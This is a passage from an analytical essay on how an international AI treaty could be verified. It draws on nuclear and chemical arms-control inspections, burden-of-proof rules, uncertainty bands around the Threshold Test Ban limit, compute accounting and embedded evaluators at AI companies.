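
A team of American experts spent several days at the site that May and found unfinished, empty tunnels. The State Department concluded that the tunnels contained no reactor or plant for extracting plutonium, and that their layout was unsuitable for a reactor of the type North Korea used. It added that North Korea could adapt the site with substantial changes. The site was still empty on a second visit a year later.

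It took nine months and a large amount of food aid to establish that the accusation was wrong. This still did far less harm than using force or abandoning an agreement that was keeping known plutonium facilities shut would have done. But giving aid in return for access sets an awkward precedent, because a state can profit by building a suspicious site and demanding aid before it allows an inspection. The visit also cleared only one site. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of a secret uranium enrichment programme, and in 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist an enrichment plant elsewhere.

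### What carries over to AI

A state that deletes a forbidden model without witnesses will be in Iraq's position, unable to prove its compliance even if it has complied fully. Deletion leaves even less evidence than Iraq's dumping of anthrax, which left traces in the soil. A treaty could require inspectors to witness deletions and developers to keep tamper-resistant logs of training runs from the start. Neither measure would prove that nobody had made a copy, but both would be far more useful than a reconstruction from memory years later.

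The cheater's dilemma may be worse for AI, because states will make honest mistakes about their own models, as OpenAI's staff did with GPT-5.6 Sol. If correcting a mistake brings punishment or renewed scrutiny of every earlier statement, governments will be tempted to stay silent. A treaty could instead let states correct their declarations without penalty for a set period after it takes effect. This would also benefit states that lied deliberately, but Iraq's experience suggests that this is often worth accepting, since in 1991 its own scientists wanted to disclose everything and lost the argument.

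Negotiators can also decide in advance what ends an inquiry. UNSCOM could reasonably refuse to give Iraq a list of what would end its inquiry, because Iraq had already hidden weapons that inspectors might not know to ask about. States that sign an AI treaty before anyone has broken it could agree on the records each must produce and on a judge that no single rival can block. These terms would settle questions about procedure more easily than questions about capability, which are closer to the dispute over VX. Experts had good reasons to think that Iraq could make VX in quantity, and no document could prove that it had failed to learn how.

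Some features of the Iraqi case are unlikely to recur. Iraq had just lost a war and had no right to refuse inspectors, and its opponents could bomb it with little fear of retaliation. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so neither could impose that kind of inspection on the other, and a war over a mistaken suspicion could be far more destructive than the war in Iraq. Sanctions would also hurt both countries, which gives each some reason to check more carefully before accusing the other.

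Site visits will also settle fewer questions about AI. At Kumchang-ri, the experts could see that the tunnels were empty, and their shape ruled out one kind of reactor. A building full of AI chips looks much the same whether it is running a permitted model or a forbidden one, and its owner can change the software in minutes. An inspector could usefully confirm that a suspected site is not a data centre, but would need records or monitoring devices to learn what a real data centre had been used for.

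Paragraph 19 would need changing before an AI treaty could borrow it. Nuclear inspectors can usually account for declared material, so it is a warning when they can't. Inspectors could rarely verify that a model near a capability limit complies with it, so the clause would constantly apply to honest states. It would work better if it covered things inspectors can normally check, such as chips, logs and access to declared data centres. It should also say what happens when a cyberattack or military strike destroys the records. A sensible rule might require the state to help rebuild them, without treating the loss itself as a sign of guilt.

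## Accepting declared limits backed by inspection rights

Under arms control treaties that allow inspections, the inspected state usually declares what it has, and inspectors then check whether the declaration is accurate and complete. If an AI treaty worked this way, a state's declaration that it was within a capability limit would stand until another party disproved it. The inspecting party would bear the burden of proof, but the inspected state would have to supply much of the evidence.

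### From declaration to conclusion

A declaration gives an honest state something it can prove. The state can show that a certain data centre holds the 20,000 chips it listed, and that the logs of those chips match the work it described, even though it cannot show that there is no forbidden AI anywhere on its territory.

Declarations also make random sampling possible. Suppose a state declares what each of its chips did in every hour, and 2% of the entries are false. Inspectors who check 149 randomly chosen entries have a 95% chance of picking at least one false entry, because 1 − 0.98^149 ≈ 0.95. This calculation assumes that inspectors can recognise a false entry. Sampling also cannot reveal a chip that the state did not declare. Tests of a model cannot be a random sample of its uses, because there is no complete list of those uses.

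Inspectors look for omissions by comparing the declaration with other evidence, such as suppliers' sales records, electricity use and satellite images. UN inspectors did this in Iraq when they compared the anthrax it had declared with its imports of growth medium. A mismatch gives inspectors a specific question to ask, but it doesn't prove a violation.

Inspectors then need access to the declared sites. Arms Control Association's *On-Site Inspections*, a research paper from the mid-2000s, distinguishes routine inspections, which follow a schedule or quota, from challenge inspections, which a party requests to clear up something suspicious. The parties to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty carried out 851 inspections in 13 years. Under START I, a 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, governments exchanged a large body of data and updated it every six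 months. Inspectors were still checking that data about twice a month when the paper appeared.

Visits can also correct mistaken intelligence. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, showed the UN Security Council images of what he called decontamination trucks at a suspected chemical weapons site in Iraq. According to the Arms Control Association, they were probably water trucks, and inspectors had already seen them up close.

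For decades the IAEA mostly monitored facilities that states had declared, and some states took advantage of this. The agency's Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which a state can add to its safeguards agreement, gives inspectors access to all parts of the nuclear fuel cycle and to every building on a nuclear site. They can also take environmental samples elsewhere. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting.

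When a state has such a protocol in force, the IAEA can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. For most other states, its conclusion covers only the material they declared. The broader conclusion requires that inspectors have seen no indication that the state diverted declared material, and no indication of undeclared material or activities. The agency infers that nothing undeclared exists from a search it considers thorough enough, without proving it, and makes the judgement again every year. It first reached the conclusion for Japan more than four years after the protocol entered into force, which would be a very long time in AI.

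After a clean inspection, the remaining doubt is mostly about hidden sites. If half of all violators misuse declared sites and half use hidden ones, and inspections catch 90% of the first group and 20% of the second, eight of every nine violators who pass will be using hidden sites. Perfect inspections of declared sites would catch only one in nine of the violators who would otherwise pass.

### Who can stop an inspection

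Treaties have used challenge inspections to search for hidden activity, and they differ on who can block one. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member state can request an inspection of any place in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. They may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the convention. Neither the requesting state nor the inspected state takes part in the decision.

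The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, reverses this by requiring at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council to vote for an inspection. Negotiators chose 30 votes instead of a simple majority in 1996 to win China's support.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the council | 41 | 51 |
| What happens without a vote | The inspection goes ahead | There is no inspection |
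| Votes needed to change that | 31 against | 30 in favour |
| Time to decide | 12 hours | 96 hours |

Governments often prefer not to take sides between two powerful states, so how abstentions are counted matters a great deal. If a third of each council wanted an inspection, a third opposed it and a third abstained, the inspection would go ahead under the chemical weapons treaty but not under the nuclear test ban treaty. The voting rule therefore determines who bears the burden of proof over access. Under the chemical weapons rule, a request is presumed justified, while under the test ban treaty the requesting state has to persuade a majority.

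Neither rule would work between two states, because every contested request would end in a tie. An AI treaty between the United States and China would have to give each side a right to inspect without a vote, probably with an annual quota, or let an independent body decide. The two states would have to agree on the size of any quota, which the United States and the Soviet Union failed to do in 1963 for inspections of suspected nuclear tests.

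### Managed access and the duty to show compliance

A state that can't block an inspection can still protect its secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows managed access, under which the state may limit what inspectors see as long as they can still answer the question they were sent to investigate. The state can remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit sample analysis to testing for certain listed chemicals. It can also ask inspectors to choose a number of buildings at random instead of entering them all.

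In return, the state has "the right and the obligation to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance". If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to offer another way to resolve the concern. The test ban treaty imposes a similar duty.

This duty lies between the two burdens of proof. The inspected state doesn't have to prove that it has no chemical weapons, but it can't refuse access and leave the inspectors to make their case without offering them another way to check. A state that refused to show its AI training code, for example, might have to let inspectors repeat part of a training run on a secure computer and compare the results. The rule fits AI well because an honest state can always make the effort it requires, even though it often can't establish an upper bound on capability.

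The timing of chemical inspections suits AI less well. The chemical inspectors give at least 12 hours' notice of their arrival in the country, and the state then has up to 108 hours to let them into the suspected site. Five days may be acceptable when inspectors are looking for a production line or chemical traces. AI inspectors on that timetable could still count chips, but they would have to rely on tamper-resistant logs to learn what the chips had been doing.

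### Why nobody requests challenge inspections

By the mid-2000s the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention's inspections, had completed more than 1,300 of them in over 50 countries, according to the Arms Control Association. No member had asked for a challenge inspection, and none is known to have asked for one since, although members have made serious accusations. After the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England in 2018, Britain blamed Russia but asked the OPCW only to confirm which nerve agent the attackers had used.

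The IAEA has a comparable power to conduct special inspections, which it has used very rarely. Romania's new government invited one in 1992 to clarify work done under the previous regime. In 1993 the agency demanded access to two sites in North Korea, which refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

A request for a challenge inspection is a public accusation, and it may reveal how the accuser learned about the site. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish and the accused state gains credibility, even if it is guilty. Suppose a government is 50% sure of a violation and thinks inspectors would find proof of a real violation half the time. The inspection then has a 25% chance of finding proof, so a request is worthwhile only if the government would gain more than three times as much from proof as it would lose from a clean result. Most governments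 in that position would try quiet diplomacy first.

The threat of a challenge inspection may instead deter violations, so that nobody needs to request one. The record isn't enough to show which explanation is right. But a state that has watched its rivals go almost 30 years without requesting a challenge inspection has less reason to fear one.

Inspection quotas can make a surprise visit seem less like an accusation. Under the Stockholm Document of 1986, which covered military exercises in Europe, a state had to accept up to three inspections a year. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise the following year, and such visits soon became ordinary. An AI treaty could also set quotas, and might choose some of the sites by lot so that a visit would not imply suspicion.

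### What a state can declare about its AI

Inspectors need a clear statement to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about safety that an outsider could verify or falsify. Cotra therefore considers talk of auditing them premature. A treaty would have to specify the form of each declaration, but the items that are easiest to check reveal the least about capability.

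| Declared item | How inspectors can check it | What it shows about capability |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Count them and compare the total with sales records | How much computing power the declared sites have |
| Training runs | Compare logs with chip use and repeat samples of the work | How much computing power went into a model |
| Models | Confirm that the copy under test is the copy in use | Which model the inspectors have tested |
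| Test results | Repeat the tests | A lower bound |

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips instead of looking for secret data centres, because chips are specialised and few companies can make them. At first, inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Later, chips could report their location, for instance by responding to servers around the world quickly enough to show that they are nearby. This would require better protection against tampering.

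To check a declared test result, inspectors have to know that they are testing the right model, and both sides have to protect their secrets during the test. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the model in a sealed part of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved. They also warn that evaluation methods are still immature, so many important properties of a model might remain unverifiable even if these security problems were solved. An authentic test can still use a weak setup, as the standard ARC-AGI-3 test did.

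Even a full account of training would leave out abilities that a model gains by reasoning for longer when it answers. Daley therefore sees monitoring training as a way to warn of possible future capabilities rather than to measure capability.

### Accounting for computing power

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) gives a concrete limit for judging how precise the accounts would have to be. This draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt progress towards AI far beyond human ability. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

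Take a data centre with 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. Suppose that they achieve 40% of this on average. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they perform

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

If the state can account for 98% of this work, the other 2% comes to about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, six times the draft's limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took less than that: 4 × 10^24 FLOP, on the estimate Scher and colleagues use. To leave less than 10^24 FLOP unexplained, the state would have to account for about 99.7% of the work. With a million chips, it would have to account for 99.97%, because the limit stays fixed while the total grows.

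Honest mistakes could easily produce a gap this large. If the state declared that its chips achieved 40% of their top speed when they achieved 41%, the difference over 90 days would be almost 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors would therefore do better to identify what each chip was doing in each hour than to estimate total operations.

Scher and Thiergart describe how a state could back a declared limit with inspections of a data centre. The data centre would keep a register of its chips' activities, and inspectors would repeat some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trusted. The inspected state would then argue that too few unverified chip-hours remained for a forbidden training run. But no data centre of the kind they describe existed when they wrote, and they judged that most of the methods they surveyed needed years of research. They were more hopeful about physical inspections,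 which can often make up for missing technology.

#### The draft's inspection provisions

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and their verification. Governments would locate existing chips by combining several sources of information:

- company reports and supply-chain records
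- national intelligence and public sources
- data on electricity consumption
- whistleblowers
- challenge inspections

Each of the two leading powers could also rely on its own intelligence gathering, which the draft supports because neither is likely to trust a shared body completely. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips, while the parties worked on tamper-resistant devices that could later replace some visits. The draft would also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or threatens verification, and inspectors would check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers.

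One provision of the draft makes the burden of proof much lighter by prohibiting anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Inspectors could prove a violation by finding a larger unmonitored group of chips, without having to learn what the chips had computed. The limit is also consistent with the ban on large training runs, because 16 H100s running at 40% of top speed would need about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP, whereas about 320 could do it in 90 days.

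None of these measures verifies a capability. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities, so they chose low limits. They also expect models trained at the limit to become more capable, perhaps much more, as algorithms and data improve. The restrictions on research are meant to slow that improvement, but it is harder to verify that people are not doing this research than to count chips.

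### Evaluators inside AI companies

In 2026 AI companies began to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that they can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about it and talk directly to staff. In his November essay, Amodei proposed making embedded evaluators one of five elements of legislation on advanced AI.

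Anthropic gave such access in October to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto the publication of their conclusions. This was a change from the terms of a smaller METR review that appeared the same month. Anthropic had the right to veto that review or redact any part of it but did neither, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

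#### METR's November findings

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes METR's largest investigation at Anthropic, into how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Between August and October, a small team spent 11 weeks examining data on computing power, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks.

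Given that range, if a treaty prohibited AI progress at more than twice the earlier pace, 11 weeks inside the company would not have settled whether it had complied. The declared pace would stand under a rule that accepts declarations, but the company would be in violation under a rule that presumes the worst.

A second finding resembled a treaty dispute even more closely. In August Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, including the risk from automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. But METR considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review would not have disproved a declaration that the models were below the threshold, but it was still useful because it identified a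 doubt that readers of the public report would have had trouble finding themselves.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for these judgements, so readers can't examine it. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. It reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the disagreement.

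Inspectors commonly keep their evidence confidential, as the OPCW and the IAEA do when they protect raw inspection data and publish or circulate conclusions. After a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state can ask inspectors to leave out confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons, but the OPCW's staff make the final decision. Anthropic, by contrast, could remove any non-public information it chose. A rival government would probably not accept an arrangement like Anthropic's, because the party under suspicion would control the evidence against itself.

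#### The narrower terms at OpenAI

In September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI. In November, the company signed agreements with METR and three other organisations. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, objected that the evaluators had very narrow assignments and no access to the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

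Apollo Research, one of the four, has a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Its staff may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, though they can ask to speak to others. They can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

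*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the pilot agreement. Treaty drafters could copy that term. A state could then protect a secret, but inspectors could report what its refusal kept them from checking, and other governments could decide how much weight to give that refusal.

These programmes are voluntary and cover companies with commercial reasons to look trustworthy. A government would take a much greater risk by giving a rival's experts free access to its leading laboratory. Funding is also a difficulty. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in independent evaluation over five years, but Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund it. A treaty body with its own budget would depend less on the organisations it inspects.

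### Secrets that inspections expose

Governments have long suspected that inspectors are spies. According to the Arms Control Association, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that inspectors were like a cat that promised to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman build a general theory around this suspicion in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). They argue that monitoring must reveal enough to assure a rival that a state is complying, but not so much that the rival could use the information to attack it. Often no level of access meets both conditions, and the states go on arming even though an agreement would have saved them both money. Coe and Vaynman found this problem in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars and in the Cold War.

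The earlier condition for compliance, (*d* − *f*) × *P* ≥ *G*, sets a minimum for *d*, the chance of catching a cheating state, and inspectors need a certain amount of access to reach it. Let *S* be the harm that this access does to the inspected state's security. The state will sign only if the treaty is worth more to it than *S*. If adequate detection required inspectors in every data centre every day, and the state would rather race than admit them, the two sides could not reach an agreement, even though both would want one if inspections did no harm.

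AI is a hard case because permitted and forbidden work can run on the same chips. Daley borrows Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's comparison of missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise from outside, so inspectors need little access to anything else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the building may contain many trade secrets. AI data centres are as easy to spot as silos, but their use is as ambiguous as that of a biotechnology plant. Inspectors who checked the size of a training run might also learn how fast a country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks were and which sites served its military.

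Better monitoring technology may not solve this. Software that detects more violations from the same data can also extract more secrets from it, and a rival could store the data and analyse it again years later with better tools. In the condition above, *d* rises but *S* may rise as well. Daley describes a cycle in which a state restricts access because it fears spying, which leaves its rival with more doubt, and the rival then demands more access.

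Daley's answer is a requirement called filterability. Inspections should show whether a state complied without exposing other information, and the inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. Arms control has older examples of the first half of this idea. Under START, the inspected side could keep a missile's warheads covered while inspectors counted them, so the inspectors learned the number but little about the design. For AI, a chip might use cryptography to confirm that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the code or data.

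Such methods remain largely untested against a determined government. Daley cites research that measured and reduced information leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but considers it a conjecture that a whole inspection system could do the same against a state trying to learn more. Hundreds of individually harmless answers may together reveal a laboratory's schedule to a rival. Scher and Thiergart add that the secure areas of existing chips may not withstand attacks by well-funded states. Rules for inspectors also cannot restrict what intelligence agencies learn by other means, so Daley wants joint trials of inspection methods to test for both leaks and detection.

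Filtering what inspectors learn also works better for some declarations than for others. A yes-or-no answer may be enough to verify that a training run stayed below 10^24 FLOP, because the answer has a definite meaning. But if inspectors learned only that a model had failed a test of a forbidden capability, they could not judge whether a better setup would have changed the result. They would need to see the prompts, the tools and the model's attempts, which the inspected state may want to keep secret.

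## Tolerating a band of uncertainty around a limit

Inspectors can't measure a declared number exactly. If a treaty caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP and an inspector estimates one at 1.05 × 10^24, the state may have broken the rule, or the estimate may be 5% too high. A treaty can allow for this with an uncertainty band around the limit.

The measurement error is how far estimates tend to fall from the truth. The action line is the measured value above which the inspecting party acts. Negotiators choose the limit, and instruments and access largely determine the error. The action line depends on how many false accusations the parties will tolerate. The United States and the Soviet Union argued about all of this for 16 years under a treaty on nuclear tests.

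### The 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of July 1974 prohibits underground nuclear tests with a yield above 150 kilotons (equal to 150,000 tons of TNT), about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The two countries' leaders chose this figure rather than deriving it from a technical calculation. A Soviet negotiator recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007) that the delegation left the decision to them and expected something between 100 and 300 kilotons. A threshold that allowed a one-megaton test would have been hard to justify to other countries.

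Each side estimated the other's yields from seismic waves recorded far from the explosion. Seismologists convert the magnitude *m* of those waves into a yield *Y* with a formula of the form

*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*,

where *b* is about 0.75 for large explosions and *a* depends on the rock. Because the scale is logarithmic, small errors in magnitude become large errors in yield. Misjudging the magnitude by 0.1 changes the estimated yield by a factor of about 1.36.

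The treaty's original protocol required the parties to exchange geological data on their test sites, and the yields of some past explosions, so that each could calibrate its formula. But they were to exchange the data only on ratification, and for many years neither ratified. The United States held back in large part because of doubts about verification, so the lack of data helped delay the ratification that would have supplied it. In 1976 each government announced that it would observe the limit anyway.

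The Soviet side also raised the problem of accidental breaches. Weapons designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so a test planned for 150 kilotons may turn out larger. According to *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, the two governments reached an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, but either party could ask for consultations about them. The United States added that it would check whether each breach was part of a general attempt to get around the treaty.

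This understanding specified how many breaches were allowed but not how large they could be, since nobody defined "slight". The omission was deliberate, at least on the American side. In 1976 Brent Scowcroft, President Gerald Ford's national security adviser, instructed the American ambassador not to commit to any permissible size of breach. His *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)* also confirms that the United States would design tests for yields up to 150 kilotons. If actual yields are equally likely to fall above or below the design yield, half of the tests designed for 150 kilotons will exceed the limit, and about four of them a year would use up the allowance. The memo therefore asks officials to recommend ways of making that less likely.

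Keeping the band's width vague stopped a rival from planning tests to fill it. It also left the two governments with no agreed way to tell a slight breach from a violation.

### Placing the action line

The understanding covered designers' errors, but the other side's errors in measuring a yield were much larger. Suppose that 95% of seismic estimates are within a factor of 2 of the truth, so that estimates for a 150-kiloton test nearly always fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. If estimates are as likely to be high as low, half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons will appear to exceed the limit, and a government that acted on every such estimate would accuse a compliant rival each time.

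To hold false alarms to 5%, it has to move the action line up. Errors of this kind multiply the true value, so the calculation uses logarithms. If ln(estimate/true yield) follows a normal distribution, 95% of its values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of zero, which makes the standard deviation ln 2/1.96 ≈ 0.354. Only 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above zero. The action line is therefore

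150 × e^(1.645 × 0.354) ≈ 268 kilotons.

If better instruments bring 95% of estimates within a factor of 1.3 of the true yield, the standard deviation falls to 0.134 and the line to about 187 kilotons. Whether 5% is the right rate of false alarms depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed violation, as does the threshold *t* for acting on suspicion.

By the same arithmetic, a treaty that puts the burden of proof on the inspected state would set its action line at 84 kilotons, because inspectors would need a reading below that to be equally confident that a test was within the limit.

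| Who bears the burden of proof | Action line, factor of 2 | Action line, factor of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| The inspected state must show compliance | 84 kt | 120 kt |
| Neither (the reading is taken at face value) | 150 kt | 150 kt |
| The inspecting party must show a violation | 268 kt | 187 kt |

With the line at 84 kilotons, a state that wanted a 95% chance of clearing itself could test at no more than about 47 kilotons, less than a third of what the treaty permits. Better instruments reduce the loss to whichever side bears the burden of proof, so improving the measurement may be an easier way to settle an argument about who should bear it.

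### What a cheat could gain

A band protects honest states, but a dishonest one can use it too. These are the chances that a single test will read above the action line when the inspecting party bears the burden:

| True yield | Factor of 2 (line at 268 kt) | Factor of 1.3 (line at 187 kt) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 kt | 5% | 5% |
| 175 kt | 11% | 31% |
| 200 kt | 20% | 69% |
| 250 kt | 42% | 99% |
| 300 kt | 62% | Almost 100% |

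A cheat who accepts an even chance of setting off an alarm can test at 268 kilotons, 79% over the limit, if the tests are monitored with the poorer instruments, and at 187 kilotons, 25% over, if they are monitored with the better ones. The military gain is proportionally smaller, because the radius of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of yield. The radius would be 21% larger in the first case and 8% larger in the second.

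Cheating is also harder to hide when a state does it repeatedly. Ten tests at 200 kilotons would produce at least one reading above 268 about 90% of the time. But ten legal tests at 150 would do so 40% of the time, so a single high reading in a year is weak evidence of cheating. A government could act only after three readings above 268 in one year. With the poorer instruments, it would then accuse a compliant state in about 1% of years and a cheating state in 33%. With the better instruments, it would catch the cheating state almost every year.

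Averaging works better still. With a factor of 2 uncertainty, the geometric mean of ten estimates would exceed about 180 kilotons only 5% of the time if every test were at 150 kilotons, but 82% of the time if every test were at 200. All of these figures assume that the errors in different tests are independent. If every estimate is wrong in the same direction, more tests make the inspecting party more confident of the wrong answer.

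### The dispute over the formula

American estimates of Soviet yields had such a shared error. The United States knew the yields of its own explosions in Nevada, so analysts could fit the seismic formula there. The main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan, lies on older, colder rock that absorbs less of the seismic waves' energy. The same explosion therefore produces a larger magnitude there, and the Nevada formula overestimates its yield.

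If *a* is 0.3 higher in Kazakhstan than in Nevada and analysts ignore the difference, they overestimate every yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. A legal 150-kiloton test would then appear to be about 377 kilotons, far above either action line. Seismologists agreed that a correction was needed but disagreed about its size.

In a public report to Congress in January 1984, President Ronald Reagan called several Soviet tests a "likely violation" of the limit, while conceding that the evidence was ambiguous. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, a critic's account, describes Soviet tests whose central estimates were well above 150 kilotons and accuses the Carter administration of withholding the facts. It also alleges that the Soviets nearly doubled the yields of their tests within a year of a change in method that halved American estimates. If so, they may have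 been exploiting the band, or they may just have been testing closer to a limit they were entitled to reach.

Other evidence pointed to compliance. In a 1984 study, Lynn Sykes and Inés Cifuentes used a different kind of seismic wave to calibrate the Kazakh site and found that the seven largest Soviet explosions between 1976 and 1982 had nearly identical yields, all close to 150 kilotons. This clustering at the limit suggests that the Soviet government was observing it, since it would otherwise have had little reason to stop there. In 1986 the CIA changed its method, which lowered its estimates by about a fifth. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, concluded in 1988 that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with the limit.

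The charge had rested on a constant in an equation, and measuring explosions of known size could settle it. Von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine (1987) describe a stalemate in *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban*. Moscow had halted its tests for 18 months and wanted a complete ban, which the Reagan administration rejected for the foreseeable future. But in November 1987 the two governments began negotiating better verification, and the following year each let the other's experts measure one explosion at its test site.

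The United States and the Soviet Union used the hydrodynamic method, in which engineers lower a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and engineers calculate the yield from how fast the cable shortens. The American government said this method was accurate to about a factor of 1.3. The two countries' June 1990 protocol allows it for tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons and allows on-site inspection above 35. A state could still avoid the hydrodynamic measurement by declaring 45 kilotons and firing 160. But if seismic estimates are accurate to a factor of 2, they would put such a test below 50 kilotons less than once in a thousand times.

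The treaty entered into force in December 1990. Its rules had taken a long time to write, but the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test that October, and neither it nor its successors ever conducted a test under those rules.

### A band set by what matters

The test ban's action line is based on the accuracy of the instruments, while the IAEA starts from the potential harm. Its unit is the significant quantity, roughly the amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. That is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The 60% enriched uranium in Iran that inspectors have not seen since June 2025 comes to about ten significant quantities.

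Inspectors plan their work so that they would probably notice the loss of one such quantity. They do not make an accusation over a few missing grams, because no plant can account for every gram. Some critics think the band is too wide. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine argued in the 1990s that a skilled designer needs much less.

A band based on harm can also be narrower than the instruments allow. Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it with a standard error of 1%, or 80 kilograms. If inspectors accept a 5% rate of false alarms, they would raise an alarm when measurements show more than 132 kilograms missing. A theft would have to reach about 263 kilograms, or about 33 significant quantities, to have a 95% chance of triggering that alarm. Inspectors therefore take inventory more often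 and add cameras, seals and continuous monitoring, which can reveal a theft without weighing the plutonium.

A good test of whether a limit is verifiable is how much harm the largest violation inspectors could miss would do. If it would do little harm, the treaty can tolerate it. If it would do great harm, inspectors need better evidence, or negotiators need to set a lower limit that leaves room for error.

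### Perplexity as a limit on AI

Log-perplexity, the measure that OpenAI's leaders suggested in November 2026, is AI's closest equivalent to the kiloton. It is also called loss. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To calculate log-perplexity, testers take a text the model has not seen, look up the probability it gave to each token that came next, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A lower score means better predictions. A log-perplexity of 0.70 means that the model gave the correct tokens a typical probability of about 50%.

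On November 22, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the case for perplexity as a measure of AI capability. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes training a model to predict text as the source of the intelligence that other methods harness. Perplexity also has practical advantages over benchmarks. It doesn't reach a maximum score as quickly, it summarises broad ability in one number, and testers can measure it before the later stages of training. Pachocki proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a stated milestone.

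*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, without knowing what they will be. This range is a forecast, not an uncertainty band, and Pachocki did not name it as the first limit. It is close to the 0.761 measured for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and the 0.732 measured for an unreleased model in November.

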